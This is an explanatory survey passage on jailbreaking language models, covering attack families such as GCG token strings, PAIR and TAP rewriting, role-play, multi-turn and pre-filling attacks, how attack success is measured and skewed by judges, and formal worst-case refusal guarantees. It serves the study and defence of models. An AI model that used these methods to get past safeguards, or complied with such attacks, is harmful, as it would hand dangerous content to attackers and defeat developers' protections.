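# Formal adversarial objectives for refusing harmful outputs from language models under attack

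## What is a jailbreak, and how is resistance to one measured?

A large language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and continues it with more text, called the completion. Companies that offer these models to the public train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with fraud, malware or weapons. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, that gets the model to produce a harmful completion it would otherwise refuse to give. People began sharing jailbreaks online within weeks of ChatGPT's release. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers 1,405 jailbreaks from December 2022 to December 2023, collected from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and public datasets.

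To resist jailbreaks, a model has to give harmful completions a low probability, even when someone has chosen the prompt to raise that probability.

### How a model arrives at a completion

Models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given all the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The program picks one, appends it and computes again. The probability of a whole completion $y = (y_1, \dots, y_H)$ after a prompt $x$ is therefore a product:

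$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{H} p_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1})$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built their attack on this formula in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, and later papers on attack and defence also use it.

If the program always picks the most likely token, the same prompt always produces the same completion. If it samples, as chatbots usually do, the model can refuse a prompt on one try and answer it on the next. The opening of a completion matters especially, because the probability of every later token depends on it. A completion that starts by agreeing tends to continue that way, and Zou and colleagues describe the model as having switched into a kind of "mode".

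Refusal training adjusts these probabilities. Human raters or another model choose between completions, and the developer changes $\theta$ to make the preferred ones more likely. For a harmful request, the preferred completion is a refusal. This works well on requests that resemble the training data, but the objective averages over that data and has no term for the worst prompt someone might write. Zhou, Li and Wang (2024) write in *Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* that matching human preferences "does not generally account for adversaries".

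Shen and colleagues found that models trained on human feedback resisted harmful questions asked plainly but resisted jailbreaks only weakly. The five most effective jailbreak prompts succeeded 95% of the time on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A November 2023 version of ChatGPT made most of the collected prompts less effective, but when the researchers changed 10% of the words in the most effective ones, their success rate rose from 48% back up to 86%. OpenAI's changes seem to have protected against the known wordings better than against the tactic behind them.

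### The families of attack

A threat model specifies what the attacker wants, what it sees, what it may change and what resources it can use. Threat models differ mainly in what the attacker sees. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, while one with white-box access also sees its weights and gradients. A gradient measures how the output would change if the input changed slightly.

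**Optimised token strings.** Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a white-box attack by Zou and colleagues, appends a string of tokens, usually gibberish, to the unchanged request. It searches for the string that minimises $-\log p_\theta(y^\star \mid x)$, where $y^\star$ is a short opening that agrees to the request. GCG elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from the open model Vicuna, and strings optimised on open models also worked on commercial ones.

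*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced PAIR, in which an attacker model rewrites the request in ordinary language, reads the target's reply and tries again. PAIR sends at most 90 queries per request, compared with roughly 256,000 for GCG. It succeeded on 88% of requests with Vicuna, 48% with GPT-4, 4% with Llama 2 and none with Claude 2. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, which generates several rewrites at each step and discards the unpromising ones before sending the rest to the target. On GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94% of requests, compared with 78% for PAIR, and used 60% fewer queries.

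**Hand-written role-play** prompts circulate online, and many cast the model as a character exempt from the usual rules. They are long, averaging 555 tokens in the collection of Shen and colleagues, and people often use one template for many requests.

In an **attack over several turns**, the attacker spreads the request over a conversation and builds up context until the harmful step looks like a small one. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), lists Crescendo (2024) as an example.

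### Attack success rate

The usual measure of resistance is the attack success rate (ASR). Take $N$ harmful requests $g_1, \dots, g_N$, attack the model on each, and let a judge $J$ return 1 if the resulting completion $y_i$ does what the request asked for and 0 if not:

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J(y_i, g_i)$$

Xu and colleagues reviewed 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys, 20 of which assessed attacks by this number alone. That is heavy reliance on a number that can change a lot while the model stays the same.

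Early papers used phrase matching as the judge of whether an attack succeeded. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) counted an attack as a success unless the completion contained one of about thirty strings, mostly apologies and stock refusals. This method can mistake refusals for jailbreaks and jailbreaks for refusals. Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, describe a model that was asked for an advertisement to persuade children to eat laundry detergent. The model warned parents of the danger instead, but a phrase-matcher would count this as a jailbreak because the response contained no stock refusal. A model that complied fully but mentioned that the act was illegal would pass as having refused, because the word "illegal" is on the list.

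Most researchers now have another model do the judging. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, compared six judges with expert labels on 300 exchanges, 100 of them harmless ones that merely look harmful:

| Judge | Agreement with people | Harmless completions flagged | Harmful completions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 56.0% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 9.0% | 60.9% |
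| HarmBench's judge | 78.3% | 26.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 13.2% | 10.9% |
| GPT-4 | 90.3% | 10.0% | 9.1% |
| Llama-3-70B | 90.7% | 11.6% | 5.5% |

These error rates depend on the sample. Phrase matching agreed with people 80% of the time on the 100 exchanges in the PAIR paper. Agreement was probably this high because the sample had no harmless questions with harmless answers, which phrase matching would count as jailbreaks because they contain no refusal. HarmBench's judge agreed with people 93% of the time on its own validation set.

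Errors of this size distort the result in a way that is easy to compute. If an attack truly succeeds with probability $\alpha$, then the expected ASR, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write it, is

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes the judge catches and FPR the share of failures it wrongly flags. Put in the error rates from the PAIR paper, and an attack that works half the time would score about 30% with Llama Guard as judge and about 55% with GPT-4. Nor is it enough to use one judge throughout, because the same judge can make different errors on different models. Chouldechova and colleagues construct two systems with an identical true rate of 50% and a judge that is 80% accurate on both, and the expected scores still come out at 46% and 60%.

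Judge errors distort the score more when the judge also takes part in the attack. PAIR and TAP stop searching once the judge reports a success, so a mistaken report of success ends the search and is counted in the score. Davis and colleagues ran a refined version of GCG against one model with three small models as judges, and the ASR ranged from 6% to 88% depending on the judge. Some of that spread comes from the attack rather than the scoring, since each judge guided its own run. Their remedy has a model guess the request from the completion alone, then checks the guess against the original. It cut the spread to 12 percentage points, but it misses many real successes.

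No method of judging whether a jailbreak succeeded is clearly best. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) concludes that this is true even of majority votes among several judges. Such votes can work well. In *Break Me If You Can* (2026), people confirmed 94.2% of the successes flagged by a panel of three models, but they checked only flagged completions, so the successes the panel missed were not counted.

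Measured resistance also depends on which requests are tested. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 supposedly harmful prompts from an earlier evaluation and found, among others, a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of ten prompts about political activities, they judged one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline and two plainly fine. Models answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 prompts without any attack, which probably reflects the choice of prompts more than the models themselves.

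ASR also depends on the number of tries. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, which is 98% for $p = 0.01$ and $K = 392$. In one published comparison, a method scored 89% using the best of 392 completions per request, while GCG scored 31% with a single completion. Chouldechova and colleagues sampled Llama 2 7B fifty times on each of the 160 unaltered prompts, using a setting that makes its output more random. At least one completion counted as harmful for 83% of the prompts. The best of 17 jailbreak methods in the original study had scored 88% on that model, under a slightly different judge. An ASR without a stated number of tries is therefore close to meaningless, and an attack should have to beat plain repetition to count as clever.

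### The two standard benchmarks

Two public benchmarks standardise some of these choices. HarmBench (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has 400 text behaviours and 110 involving images, a standard completion length, and separate judges for use during an attack and for the final score. It is still good for comparing attacks under similar conditions, and *Break Me If You Can* used its requests and judge prompt to compare seven attacks on 11 models. JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours, each paired with a harmless one on the same topic, which helps detect false refusals, meaning rejections of harmless requests. This check is necessary because a model that refuses everything has an ASR of zero.

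A good score on either benchmark does not prove that a model is safe. Both have been public since early 2024, so developers can train on them, and any fixed set of attacks leaves out the ones nobody has tried. Chao and colleagues note in JailbreakBench that attacks prepared against an undefended model and replayed against a defended one give only a lower bound on the worst-case attack success rate. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, may succeed much more often.

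### The worst case, as image classifiers handle it

Researchers on image recognition had been working on worst cases for a decade by then. Mazeika and colleagues credit Szegedy and colleagues (2013) with discovering adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a neural network misclassify them, and Madry and colleagues (2017) with the standard defence, adversarial training. The defence trains the model on attacks generated against it as the training goes on. As an objective it reads

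$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

where $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $f_\theta$ the classifier and $L$ a loss that grows as the classifier goes wrong. The maximum is the inner problem: the attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that does the most damage, within a size limit $\varepsilon$. The minimum is the outer problem, in which the defender looks for the weights that hold up best against such changes. Training alternates between the two. The limit $\varepsilon$ defines the attack set, meaning all the altered inputs the attacker may use, and it also keeps the label honest, because a cat with invisible changes to its pixels is still a cat.

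Computer vision offers a precedent for defending language models, but Zou and colleagues note that practitioners almost never use its defences against adversarial attacks, because these require a lot of computing, reduce accuracy on ordinary images and usually stop only a narrowly defined kind of attack.

Language makes the inner problem harder to solve because its inputs are discrete. An attacker can change a pixel slightly in the direction of the gradient, but can only replace a token with another token. With a vocabulary of 32,000, there are about $10^{90}$ possible strings of twenty tokens, and the gradient only roughly predicts which swaps will help. GCG uses the gradient to shortlist swaps, then tests a batch of candidates exactly and keeps the best. It made Vicuna produce the exact target text in 88% of cases, compared with 25% for an earlier optimiser and 0% for two others. When a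 defence is tested, a failed attack may therefore reflect either a robust model or a weak search.

Jailbreaks also have no limit on the size of the change, so a jailbreak need not resemble the original request. Zhou and colleagues let the attacker change anything in the user's part of the prompt, up to the maximum length, and do not require the result to be stealthy or keep the same meaning. Xu and colleagues define success by comparing the completion with the original request, because the rewritten prompt may no longer show what the attacker wants. Adversarial training for image classifiers makes the output steadier under small changes, but for language models, as Mazeika and colleagues point out, it has to restrict what the model may output at all. Without an $\varepsilon$ to bound the maximization, a formal objective for refusal has to specify in some other way which prompts the attacker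 may use.

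## How can refusal under attack be stated as a guarantee, and against which attackers?

Language models have no pixel limit to bound the attacks, so any guarantee must specify the attack set, for example "the request followed by any twenty tokens" or "anything a user can type". The attack set of a harmful request $g$, written $\mathcal{A}(g)$, includes $g$ itself. Once this set is fixed, resistance to jailbreaks becomes an inequality that someone can try to prove or refute.

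### The strongest guarantee

Take a prompt $x$ and add up the probabilities of all the completions that a judge $J$ counts as fulfilling $g$:

$$H_\theta(x,g)=\sum_{y\,:\,J(y,g)=1}p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

The sum is the chance that one completion sampled from the model will be harmful. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, call it harmful reachability. The strongest guarantee limits it for every prompt in the attack set, and limits false refusals as well:

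$$H_\theta(x,g)\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } g \text{ and every } x\in\mathcal{A}(g),\qquad F(\theta)\le\eta$$

Here $F(\theta)$ is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses, and $\varepsilon$ and $\eta$ are small probabilities that the developer chooses. Without the limit on $F(\theta)$, a model that refuses everything would qualify.

*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) treats jailbreaking as the feasibility problem of finding a prompt for which the judge returns 1, assuming that the model always gives the same completion to the same prompt. The guarantee is then that the attack set contains no such prompt. Chatbots usually sample their completions, so the guarantee must instead limit the probability that the judge returns 1.

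A guarantee also has to specify whether a completion that starts out harmful can become harmless as it continues. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) require that every continuation of a harmful opening count as harmful, so a completion that gives working instructions and then apologises is still a jailbreak.

Nobody can compute $H$ exactly for a real model, because the number of possible completions grows exponentially with their length. Sampling gives a statistical limit. Nazeri and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to bound an unknown probability from repeated yes-or-no trials. If $n$ sampled completions include no harmful one, then with 99% confidence

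$$H\le 1-0.005^{1/n}$$

A hundred clean completions therefore show only that $H$ is below about 5.2%, and lowering that limit to 0.1% takes about 5,300. These counts are for a single prompt, and the attack set may contain $10^{90}$ prompts. The limit also holds only for the sampling settings used, such as temperature, which controls how random the sampling is. In one example, Nazeri and colleagues saw no harmful completions at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0.

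They also prove lower bounds, using an algorithm that explores part of the tree of possible completions, steers towards harmful branches, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful completions it finds. Any harmful completions it misses would only make $H$ larger, so the sum is a guaranteed lower bound if the judge is right. Unlike a proof of safety, which has to account for every harmful completion, a proof that a model is unsafe on a prompt needs only a few.

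A model that refuses can still have a large $H$. Kapoor and colleagues tested four open models that refused all 100 JailbreakBench requests when decoding always picked the most likely token. Their estimates of $H$ ranged from 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.211 for Mistral 7B. The tree behind these estimates kept at most two tokens at each of eight steps, so the judge evaluated only the openings of completions. The estimates still correlated with the success rate over 100 sampled completions, with a rank correlation between 0.53 and 0.73 depending on the model. Taking the highest value over 18 jailbreak templates raised the estimate to 0.144 for Llama and 0.782 for Mistral. The guarantee needs a maximum over all the prompts that someone could try, not just those already tried.

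### Worst case or average

Most published results rest on something weaker. A common choice is to replace "every prompt" with an average over a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of attacks:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[H_\theta(x,g)\big]\le\varepsilon$$

This form is practical because researchers can estimate an average by sampling. *Lumos* (2025), for instance, drew 50 random jailbreaks for each of ten requests and computed bounds on the probability that the model's answer is safe. For the open model Qwen3-4B, the lower bound averaged 0.52 over the ten requests and the upper bound averaged 0.76. On three of the ten, however, the upper bound was only 0.21, so an attacker who can choose the request could pick one of those and get an unsafe answer at least 79% of the time.

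Adversarial training usually aims at a mixture of average and worst case. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, write its target as the population robust risk,

$$\mathcal{R}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}L(x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

where $q$ is the distribution of natural prompts and completions, and $\Delta$ is a set of small changes around each prompt. The attacker gets the worst change within $\Delta$ but has no say over where in $q$ to start. Developers do not have $q$ either, only a finite sample of it, and so they minimise the risk on the sample. Hu and colleagues blame this gap for a familiar kind of failure, in which a model refuses a carefully optimised string but answers when someone puts the same request in the past tense or in another language.

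Zhang and Birrell (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, let the attacker shift the training distribution by up to a set distance, and minimise the loss under the worst such shift. With a distance of zero, this is the average loss over the training examples, and as the distance grows, it approaches the worst-case loss over those examples. But in this formulation the attacker can only reweight existing training examples, so it cannot introduce a kind of attack that is missing from them.

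A hypothetical example shows how much the form of the guarantee matters. Suppose model A gives harmful completions with probability 0 on plain requests, 0.001 on optimised token strings and 0.9 on role-play, while model B gives them with probability 0.05 on each.

| What the guarantee covers | Model A | Model B | Safer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over plain requests | 0 | 0.05 | A |
| Worst case over plain requests and token strings | 0.001 | 0.05 | A |
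| Worst case over plain requests, token strings and role-play | 0.9 | 0.05 | B |
| Average over traffic that is 98% plain, 1% token strings and 1% role-play | 0.009 | 0.05 | A |

Adding role-play to the attack set reverses the ranking. A developer who tested only token strings could report that A is fifty times safer than B, and would be correct for that attack set.

A has the lower average however the remaining 2% of traffic is divided, since it would average 0.018 even if all of that traffic were role-play. B becomes safer on average only when role-play exceeds about 5.6% of traffic, and users who learn that role-play works may well push it past that share. An attacker who could multiply any family's share by up to ten, in the spirit of Zhang and Birrell, would raise A's average to 0.09, and B would then be safer.

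The right form depends on the harm. If the damage grows with the number of bad completions, as it does with insults or spam, the average is a reasonable measure. If one answer gives a determined person what they need to make a weapon, the average is nearly irrelevant, because that person will look for a prompt that works.

### One try and many tries

A limit on $H$ is a limit on one try. Suppose that $H\le\varepsilon$ on every prompt in the attack set and that each try starts a fresh conversation. The attacker may read each reply before choosing the next prompt, but whatever the choice, the next try fails with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. All $N$ tries therefore fail with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^N$, and

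$$P(\text{at least one success in } N \text{ tries})\le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^N\le N\varepsilon$$

Model B looks much worse when an attacker can try repeatedly. If each plain request succeeds with probability 0.05, at least one of twenty independent requests succeeds with probability $1-0.95^{20}$, about 64%. Twenty token strings sent to model A succeed at least once about 2% of the time, and an attacker would need roughly 1,025 of them to reach 64%. But role-play gets through A with probability 0.99 within two tries. To keep an attacker's chance of success to 5% over twenty tries, a developer needs $\varepsilon$ to be about 0.26%, and over 10,000 tries about 0.0005%.

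Repeating a request can work on real models. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an apparent success rate of 100% from sending unchanged requests many times, when the judge looked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% with a stricter judge and 42% in an informal manual review. Some of the successes gained by repetition may be incoherent text that the judge misclassified, but the manual figure suggests that many are real.

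The formula $1-(1-p)^N$ holds for one request with a fixed chance $p$ of success per try, but it can be wrong when $p$ is an average over many requests. With an average of 5%, twenty tries bring the ASR to 64% if every request succeeds 5% of the time, but leave it at 5% if 5% of requests always succeed and the rest never do. Real data lie in between. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes some requests that succeed on nearly every try and a long tail that succeed rarely, with a large share that never succeeded in 100 tries.

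In *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) model this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities between 0 and 1. Under their model, the share of requests still unbroken after $N$ tries shrinks like $N^{-\alpha}$, where a small $\alpha$ means many requests have a success chance close to zero. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the ASR after 1,000 tries to within two percentage points on average, compared with 12 points for a simpler method.

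The ranking of attacks can also change as the number of tries grows. Feng and colleagues found that, against GPT-4.1-mini, random changes to the text of a request did worse than another attack on the first try but overtook it by the fifteenth. A single Beta curve fits poorly when some requests never succeed, so *Depth, Not Breadth* adds a separate group of requests with a success chance of exactly zero. Averages across requests matter little for the strongest guarantee, because its limit has to hold for the most vulnerable request.

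An attacker needs compute both to search for a better prompt and to sample completions from the model. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, give the attacker a fixed compute budget to divide between the two. GCG, the token-string attack of Zou and colleagues, uses less than 0.01% of its compute to sample the final completion. By moving some of the budget from search to sampling, Beyer and colleagues raised success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same total compute. A low ASR from an attack that samples once may therefore reflect a poor division of compute between search and sampling.

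### The objective of Zhou and colleagues

To train or tune a defence, a developer needs a quantity that a computer can evaluate and improve. $H$ is poorly suited to this because it sums over more completions than anyone can list, and a yes-or-no judge provides no gradient. Developers therefore use a surrogate loss that stands in for harm and is easy to optimise.

Zhou and colleagues published what they describe as the first joint objective for attack and defence on language models. It uses two surrogate losses. The attacker has a harmful target completion $y^\star$, the defender has a refusal $y'$, and for a prompt $x$ the losses are

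$$L_{\text{adv}}(x)=-\log p(y^\star\mid x),\qquad L_{\text{safe}}(x)=-\log p(y'\mid x)$$

In their definitions, $y^\star$ is the completion that an ideal model of human preferences would score lowest, and $y'$ the one it would score highest. In practice specific texts have to stand in for both. The attacker picks the prompt in the attack set that makes the harmful target most likely, and the defender then makes the refusal as likely as possible on that prompt:

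$$\min_{\text{defence}}\;L_{\text{safe}}(\tilde{x})\quad\text{where}\quad\tilde{x}=\arg\min_{x\in\mathcal{A}(g)}L_{\text{adv}}(x)$$

The defence changes the probabilities and therefore the attacker's choice, so the defender has to anticipate how the attacker will respond. Zhou and colleagues pursue this objective by optimising a short piece of text that the system adds to the user's prompt.

They call the objective minimax, by analogy with adversarial training for images. In that setting, both players act on the same loss, so one's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum. Here the attacker lowers $L_{\text{adv}}$ and the defender lowers $L_{\text{safe}}$. These losses can rise or fall together, because most of the probability may lie on completions that are neither $y^\star$ nor $y'$. The objective is a bilevel problem, in which the defender minimises one function subject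 to the attacker having minimised another.

The difference affects which prompts the defender gets to see. Consider an attack set with just three prompts and these invented probabilities:

| Prompt | Harmful target $y^\star$ | Refusal $y'$ | Other harmful completions | Other harmless completions | Total harm $H$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Q | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.75 |
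| R | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

An attacker who minimises $L_{\text{adv}}$ picks P, where the target is most likely. In a zero-sum game over $L_{\text{safe}}$, the attacker would pick R, where the refusal is least likely because the model nearly always gives some other harmless output. Neither attacker finds Q, the most dangerous prompt. A defender who trains on P can reduce the loss on P to zero without learning anything about Q.

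Hu and colleagues make the game zero-sum again by training with a single loss, $\log p(y^\star\mid x)-\log p(y'\mid x)$, which the attacker raises and the defender lowers. This does not help by itself, because with the numbers in the table the attacker would still pick R. Lowering this loss can also ruin the model, since the defender can push $\log p(y^\star\mid x)$ down without limit. Hu and colleagues therefore add a penalty for drifting from the original model's answers on ordinary prompts. This penalty replaces the limit on false refusals, which has no term in the objective of Zhou and colleagues.

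The same difficulty arose earlier in robust image classification. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) point out that the usual training loss, cross-entropy, is an upper bound on the classification error. A defender can limit the error by minimising this bound, but an attacker who maximises it may cause no errors, because the bound can rise while the error stays at zero.

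In an example from Robey and colleagues, one change to a picture leaves the classifier split almost evenly among 1,000 classes, with the correct one slightly ahead. The classifier is still right, although its loss is about 6.9. Another change leaves it split between two classes with the wrong one slightly ahead, which produces an error but a loss of only about 0.7. An attacker who maximises the loss therefore picks the harmless change. Robey and colleagues conclude that attacker and defender should optimise different objectives. Whether a two-level problem is a defect therefore depends on how each player's loss relates to the harm.

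For language models the relation is simple to write down. The probabilities of all completions add up to one, so if $y^\star$ is harmful and $y'$ is not,

$$p(y^\star\mid x)\;\le\;H_\theta(x,g)\;\le\;1-p(y'\mid x)$$

The attacker raises a lower bound on harm and the defender lowers an upper bound, as Robey and colleagues recommend. The strongest guarantee would follow if the defender could bring $1-p(y'\mid x)$ below $\varepsilon$ on every prompt in the attack set. But the objective lowers it only on the prompt that the attacker's loss selects, and on Q in the table it remains at 0.80. This upper bound is also very loose, since it counts a refusal worded differently from $y'$ as harmful. Finally, $y'$ has to be a whole completion, because if it is only an opening apology, the model may continue with the harmful answer.

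### Why one unlikely string proves little

The lower bound fails the defender for a simpler reason, which is that a low $p(y^\star\mid x)$ is compatible with any value of $H$ up to almost one. For example, if training cuts the probability of $y^\star$ on prompt P from 0.30 to almost nothing, the lost probability has to move to other outputs, which may include a reworded version of the same answer.

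Any particular completion of realistic length is unlikely. If a model complies every time and gives each token it picks a probability of 0.9, a particular completion of 100 tokens has a probability of $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000. This model would satisfy a guarantee that no listed harmful text has a probability above one in 10,000, even though everything it produces is harmful.

Attackers usually target only an opening that agrees to the request, as Zou and colleagues did. This makes the search easier, but it means the attacker's objective doesn't measure harm either, because a model can agree and then say nothing harmful. In *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) describe an attack that gave the agreeing opening a probability above 60%, yet the model still finished with a harmless answer. They call the objective inconsistent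 because a better score on it need not mean a stronger attack.

Their alternative maximises the expected harmfulness of the model's output, as scored by a judge. If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this quantity is $H$ itself. The attack samples completions to estimate which changes to the prompt would raise it. Against a version of Llama 3 with a strong defence, the success rate rose from 2% with the fixed opening to 50% with the new objective. The model's weights were the same in both tests, so the 2% result was due to the weakness of the surrogate loss.

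Another way to avoid a stand-in is to base the payoffs on the outcome itself. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (2025) assigns the attacker 1 and the defender −1 if a jailbreak occurs, and both 0 otherwise, so the game is zero-sum. These payoffs describe the problem correctly but provide no gradient, so a developer has to search through possible moves.

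In their proofs about the defence, Zhou and colleagues replace the two losses with one reward, which the defender raises and the attacker lowers. The proofs therefore concern a zero-sum game, while the method solves the two-level problem. Their first proposition is that the defence never increases the ASR of the attacker it was built against, on the requests it was built with. This is plausible if the optimiser finds the best defence, since doing nothing is always an option, but the proposition sets no limit $\varepsilon$ on the remaining harm.

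The theorem for an unknown attacker cannot hold as printed. Zhou and colleagues write that the defence may do worse when the new attacker is stronger than the old one, which is surely right. But in their formula the guaranteed improvement *grows* by $n\,p$, where $n$ is the number of requests and $p$ is the probability that the new attacker is stronger. With 25 requests and $p=0.5$, the extra term is 12.5, yet no success rate can fall by more than 1. Their analysis therefore does not establish protection against attackers other than those the defence was built for.

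### The parts of a threat model

Even with a sound loss, a guarantee covers only the attackers in its threat model. Xu and colleagues set out a threat model in their survey. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) set out a harsher one in *The Attacker Moves Second* and broke twelve published defences under it. The table compares both threat models with the one Zhou and colleagues assume.

| Part of the threat model | Zhou and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Nasr and colleagues |
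|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | An answer to any request that the model would normally reject | Harmful content, with little effort and with attacks that work across prompts, tasks and models | A bypass of the particular defence, by jailbreak or by instructions hidden in data the model reads |
| Access: weights, output scores or text only | No limit stated; tests include white-box and black-box attacks | Either weights and gradients or text only | Three separate settings: weights, output scores, text only |
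| What the attacker may change | Any part of the prompt open to users, up to the maximum length | The prompt; no fine-tuning, no access to training data, no pre-filled answers | Any input the attacker can send |
| Turns and tries | New jailbreaks until one works | Repeated tries and conversations over several turns | No limit stated |
| Compute | No limit in the objective | No limit stated | Large, and deliberately not capped |
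| Knowledge of the defence | Can optimise against the defence | Not stated | Knows how the system works |

Xu and colleagues exclude fine-tuning from their survey because they want to study failures that arise from the model's own behaviour. But an attacker who fine-tunes a model trains it further, which changes its weights $\theta$, and a guarantee about the old weights does not apply to the new ones. When a model's weights are public, a guarantee that excludes fine-tuning covers only the less determined attackers.

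Pre-filling means that the attacker writes the first tokens of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The strongest guarantee does not extend to this. If the attacker supplies an opening $z$, the model's chance of going on to a harmful completion satisfies only

$$P(\text{harm}\mid x,z)\le\frac{H_\theta(x,g)}{p_\theta(z\mid x)}\le\frac{\varepsilon}{p_\theta(z\mid x)}$$

If $\varepsilon=0.001$ and the model itself would produce the opening once in 10,000 times, the right-hand side is 10, so the bound imposes no limit. A model can therefore satisfy the guarantee by refusing in its first few words and still complete any harmful response when an attacker supplies the opening. Kapoor and colleagues cite earlier work which found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a response. A guarantee against pre-filling has to include the pre-filled text in the attack set.

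An attacker who sees output scores, the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next tokens, can tell whether a failed prompt came close to succeeding. From text alone, the attacker can't distinguish a refusal where the chance of harm was 0.002 from one where it was 0.2. Withholding the scores slows the search but doesn't change $H$, so the attacker's access strongly affects a measured ASR but not a guarantee over the whole attack set.

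Conversations make the attack set and the judge harder to define. Each element of the set becomes a whole history of messages and replies. In *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense*, a reply that steers the user towards a safer topic avoids a jailbreak on that turn but keeps the game going, and may leave the attacker in a better position on the next turn. The judge also has to assess the whole conversation, because several completions can each be harmless but together give the forbidden answer.

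Nasr and colleagues set no limit on the attacker's compute because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how much compute it takes to break. This follows a tradition in computer security, going back to Kerckhoffs in 1883, of assuming that the attacker knows the system and has ample resources. Cryptographers do rely on attackers having limited compute, but breaking their systems would take more than any existing technology can supply, and a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break in 24 hours lacks that protection.

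Unlimited compute is a demanding assumption, though, and it needs care when the model samples its answers. If $H$ is above zero on even one prompt, an attacker with unlimited attempts will eventually succeed. The guarantee must therefore either achieve $\varepsilon=0$ or cap the number of attempts on the target model while leaving the search for prompts uncapped. A company can enforce such a cap, at least for each account, when it runs the model on its own servers, but not when people run the model on their own machines.

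### A defender who keeps updating

In all of these threat models the defender moves first and the attacker responds. Real defenders also get to move again, since they find jailbreaks and patch them. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, study when patching leads to a guarantee. They call an attack covered if its chance of causing harm is below a chosen threshold, so the strongest guarantee amounts to the claim that the defence covers the whole attack set. They assume that the defender repairs every attack it finds, that no repair ever comes undone, and that each uncovered attack has at least a probability $r$ of discovery in every round of testing. For a finite set of $N$ attacks, the defence then covers all of them with probability at least $1-\delta$ after

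$$t\ge\frac{\log(N/\delta)}{r}$$

rounds. With 1,000 attacks, $r=0.01$ and $\delta=0.01$, that is about 1,150 rounds. With the $10^{90}$ possible strings of twenty tokens it is only about 21,000, which sounds encouraging until one looks at $r$. If most of those strings worked as attacks at the start, a discovery rate of 1% would mean finding about $10^{88}$ of them in a round. A team that tests a million prompts per round would have an $r$ of about $10^{-84}$ at best. Patching attacks one at a time is hopeless on that scale, and each repair has to cover a large family of attacks at once.

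If the attack set keeps growing, for instance because new models accept longer prompts, the result is weaker still. Majumdar and Chavan show that the defender can eventually cover each attack without ever covering all of them at once. If the attacks are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the defender fixes one per round in that order, attack 500 stops working from round 500 onwards, but in every round the attacker can still succeed with the next attack on the list.

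## How does Robust Prompt Optimization turn the objective into a defence?

Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) is the defence that Zhou and colleagues built on their objective. Whoever runs the model adds a 20-token suffix after the user's text, in a part of the prompt that users cannot edit, to make the model refuse harmful requests even inside a jailbreak. This does not change the model's weights. A search finds the tokens in advance. It is nearly the same as GCG's search but looks for refusals instead of harmful answers, so the suffix looks like gibberish, much like GCG's strings.

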